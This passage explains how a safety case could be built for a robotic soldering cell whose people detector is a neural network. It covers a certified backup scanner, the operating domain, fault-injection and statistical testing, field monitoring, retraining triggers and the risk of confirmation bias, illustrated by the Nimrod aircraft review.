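The most important addition is a certified scanner and safety controller that can stop the arms without the neural monitor. The monitor could then slow or stop the arms sooner, but never override the scanner. Under TR 5469, this would probably move the monitor from usage level A1 to level C.

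This would sacrifice some of the productivity that led Neuromeka to choose a neural monitor. In a replay of data from ten motors, a conventional rule that stopped the arms whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table added 23 per cent to production time, which would bring it to about 196 seconds per motor. A larger protective field would add more. But before automation, the worker needed 319 seconds for this motor's soldering and two other jobs, so the cell could still pay for itself with a conventional stop.

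The operating domain has to be specific enough for a worker to notice when the cell has left it. For this cell, it would include the motor and cable types, the lighting, the scanner's position, the surrounding layout and what people may do there. The layout matters more than usual because Neuromeka trained the monitor with the arms' recorded movements and a computer model of the workspace, so a new cabinet or a changed work sequence could affect detection. The training also allowed for the scanner drifting by up to 1 centimetre, so a knock that moves it by 5 centimetres should stop the cell until someone has checked it.

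Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see whether the system responds safely. Neuromeka did this for eight production faults, such as a missing cable or a failed lamp, but none involved detecting people. For a safety case, engineers should cover the scanner, freeze its last image, delay its data by 200 milliseconds and crash the monitor's program. They should repeat these tests while an arm is moving fast, holding a part and soldering. They should also specify the expected result of each fault in advance, for example that both arms stop within a measured time and the iron moves away from anything it could burn.

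Passing such tests a few times is not enough. Neuromeka ran 60 trials for each production fault, with and without the fault present. Even if all 60 results are correct, the true error rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

Field monitoring, which SACE leaves to other guidance, continues to collect evidence after the cell goes into service. *ACCESS* (2024) argues that some safety work for robots has to move from development to operation, with a safety case that develops along with the system. In the soldering cell, the system could save data for an engineer whenever the certified scanner detected someone the neural monitor had missed. At four or five visits an hour, one shift a day would provide at least 8,000 visits a year. If the monitor missed nobody, the factory could claim a miss rate below about 0.04 per cent for visits of that kind. It would still know little about rare events, such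 as someone crawling under the table.

The team also needs to decide beforehand which changes will reopen the safety case. If it retrains the insertion network, it has to repeat the quality tests and check that the arm's speeds and positions remain within the analysed range. If it retrains the monitor, or changes the layout or the scanner, it has to repeat the tests with people. The results from the first 108 motors already describe an older version of the system, because Neuromeka added the half-second rule and the other fault checks after that run.

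### The risk of arguing for the answer one wants

Safety cases can encourage people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance and difficulty expressing uncertainty. A well-known example of the bias is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

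Such a case would be easy to write for the soldering cell. It could truthfully cite 108 motors, no reported injuries and a contact energy well below the limit for a hand. A manager with a delivery deadline might not ask about contact with the face, the hot iron or the stopping time of a hundredth of a second.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that people are also biased without them, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to check. Kim and colleagues published their distance inputs, the two failures, and a table that marks contact with the face as unsafe. An outsider can recalculate the distances and disagree, which would be impossible if the company had only declared the cell safe.

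This works only if someone has the time and independence to look for errors. An integrator could pay an outside assessor to argue the opposite, for example that the monitor will miss a worker who kneels behind the table, and require the team to answer with a test. The assessor should also see failed tests and abandoned designs, because otherwise the developer can choose which evidence to show. Even then, both sides may overlook the same hazard. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude only that better assurance methods may partly close the gap between AI-based and conventional systems.
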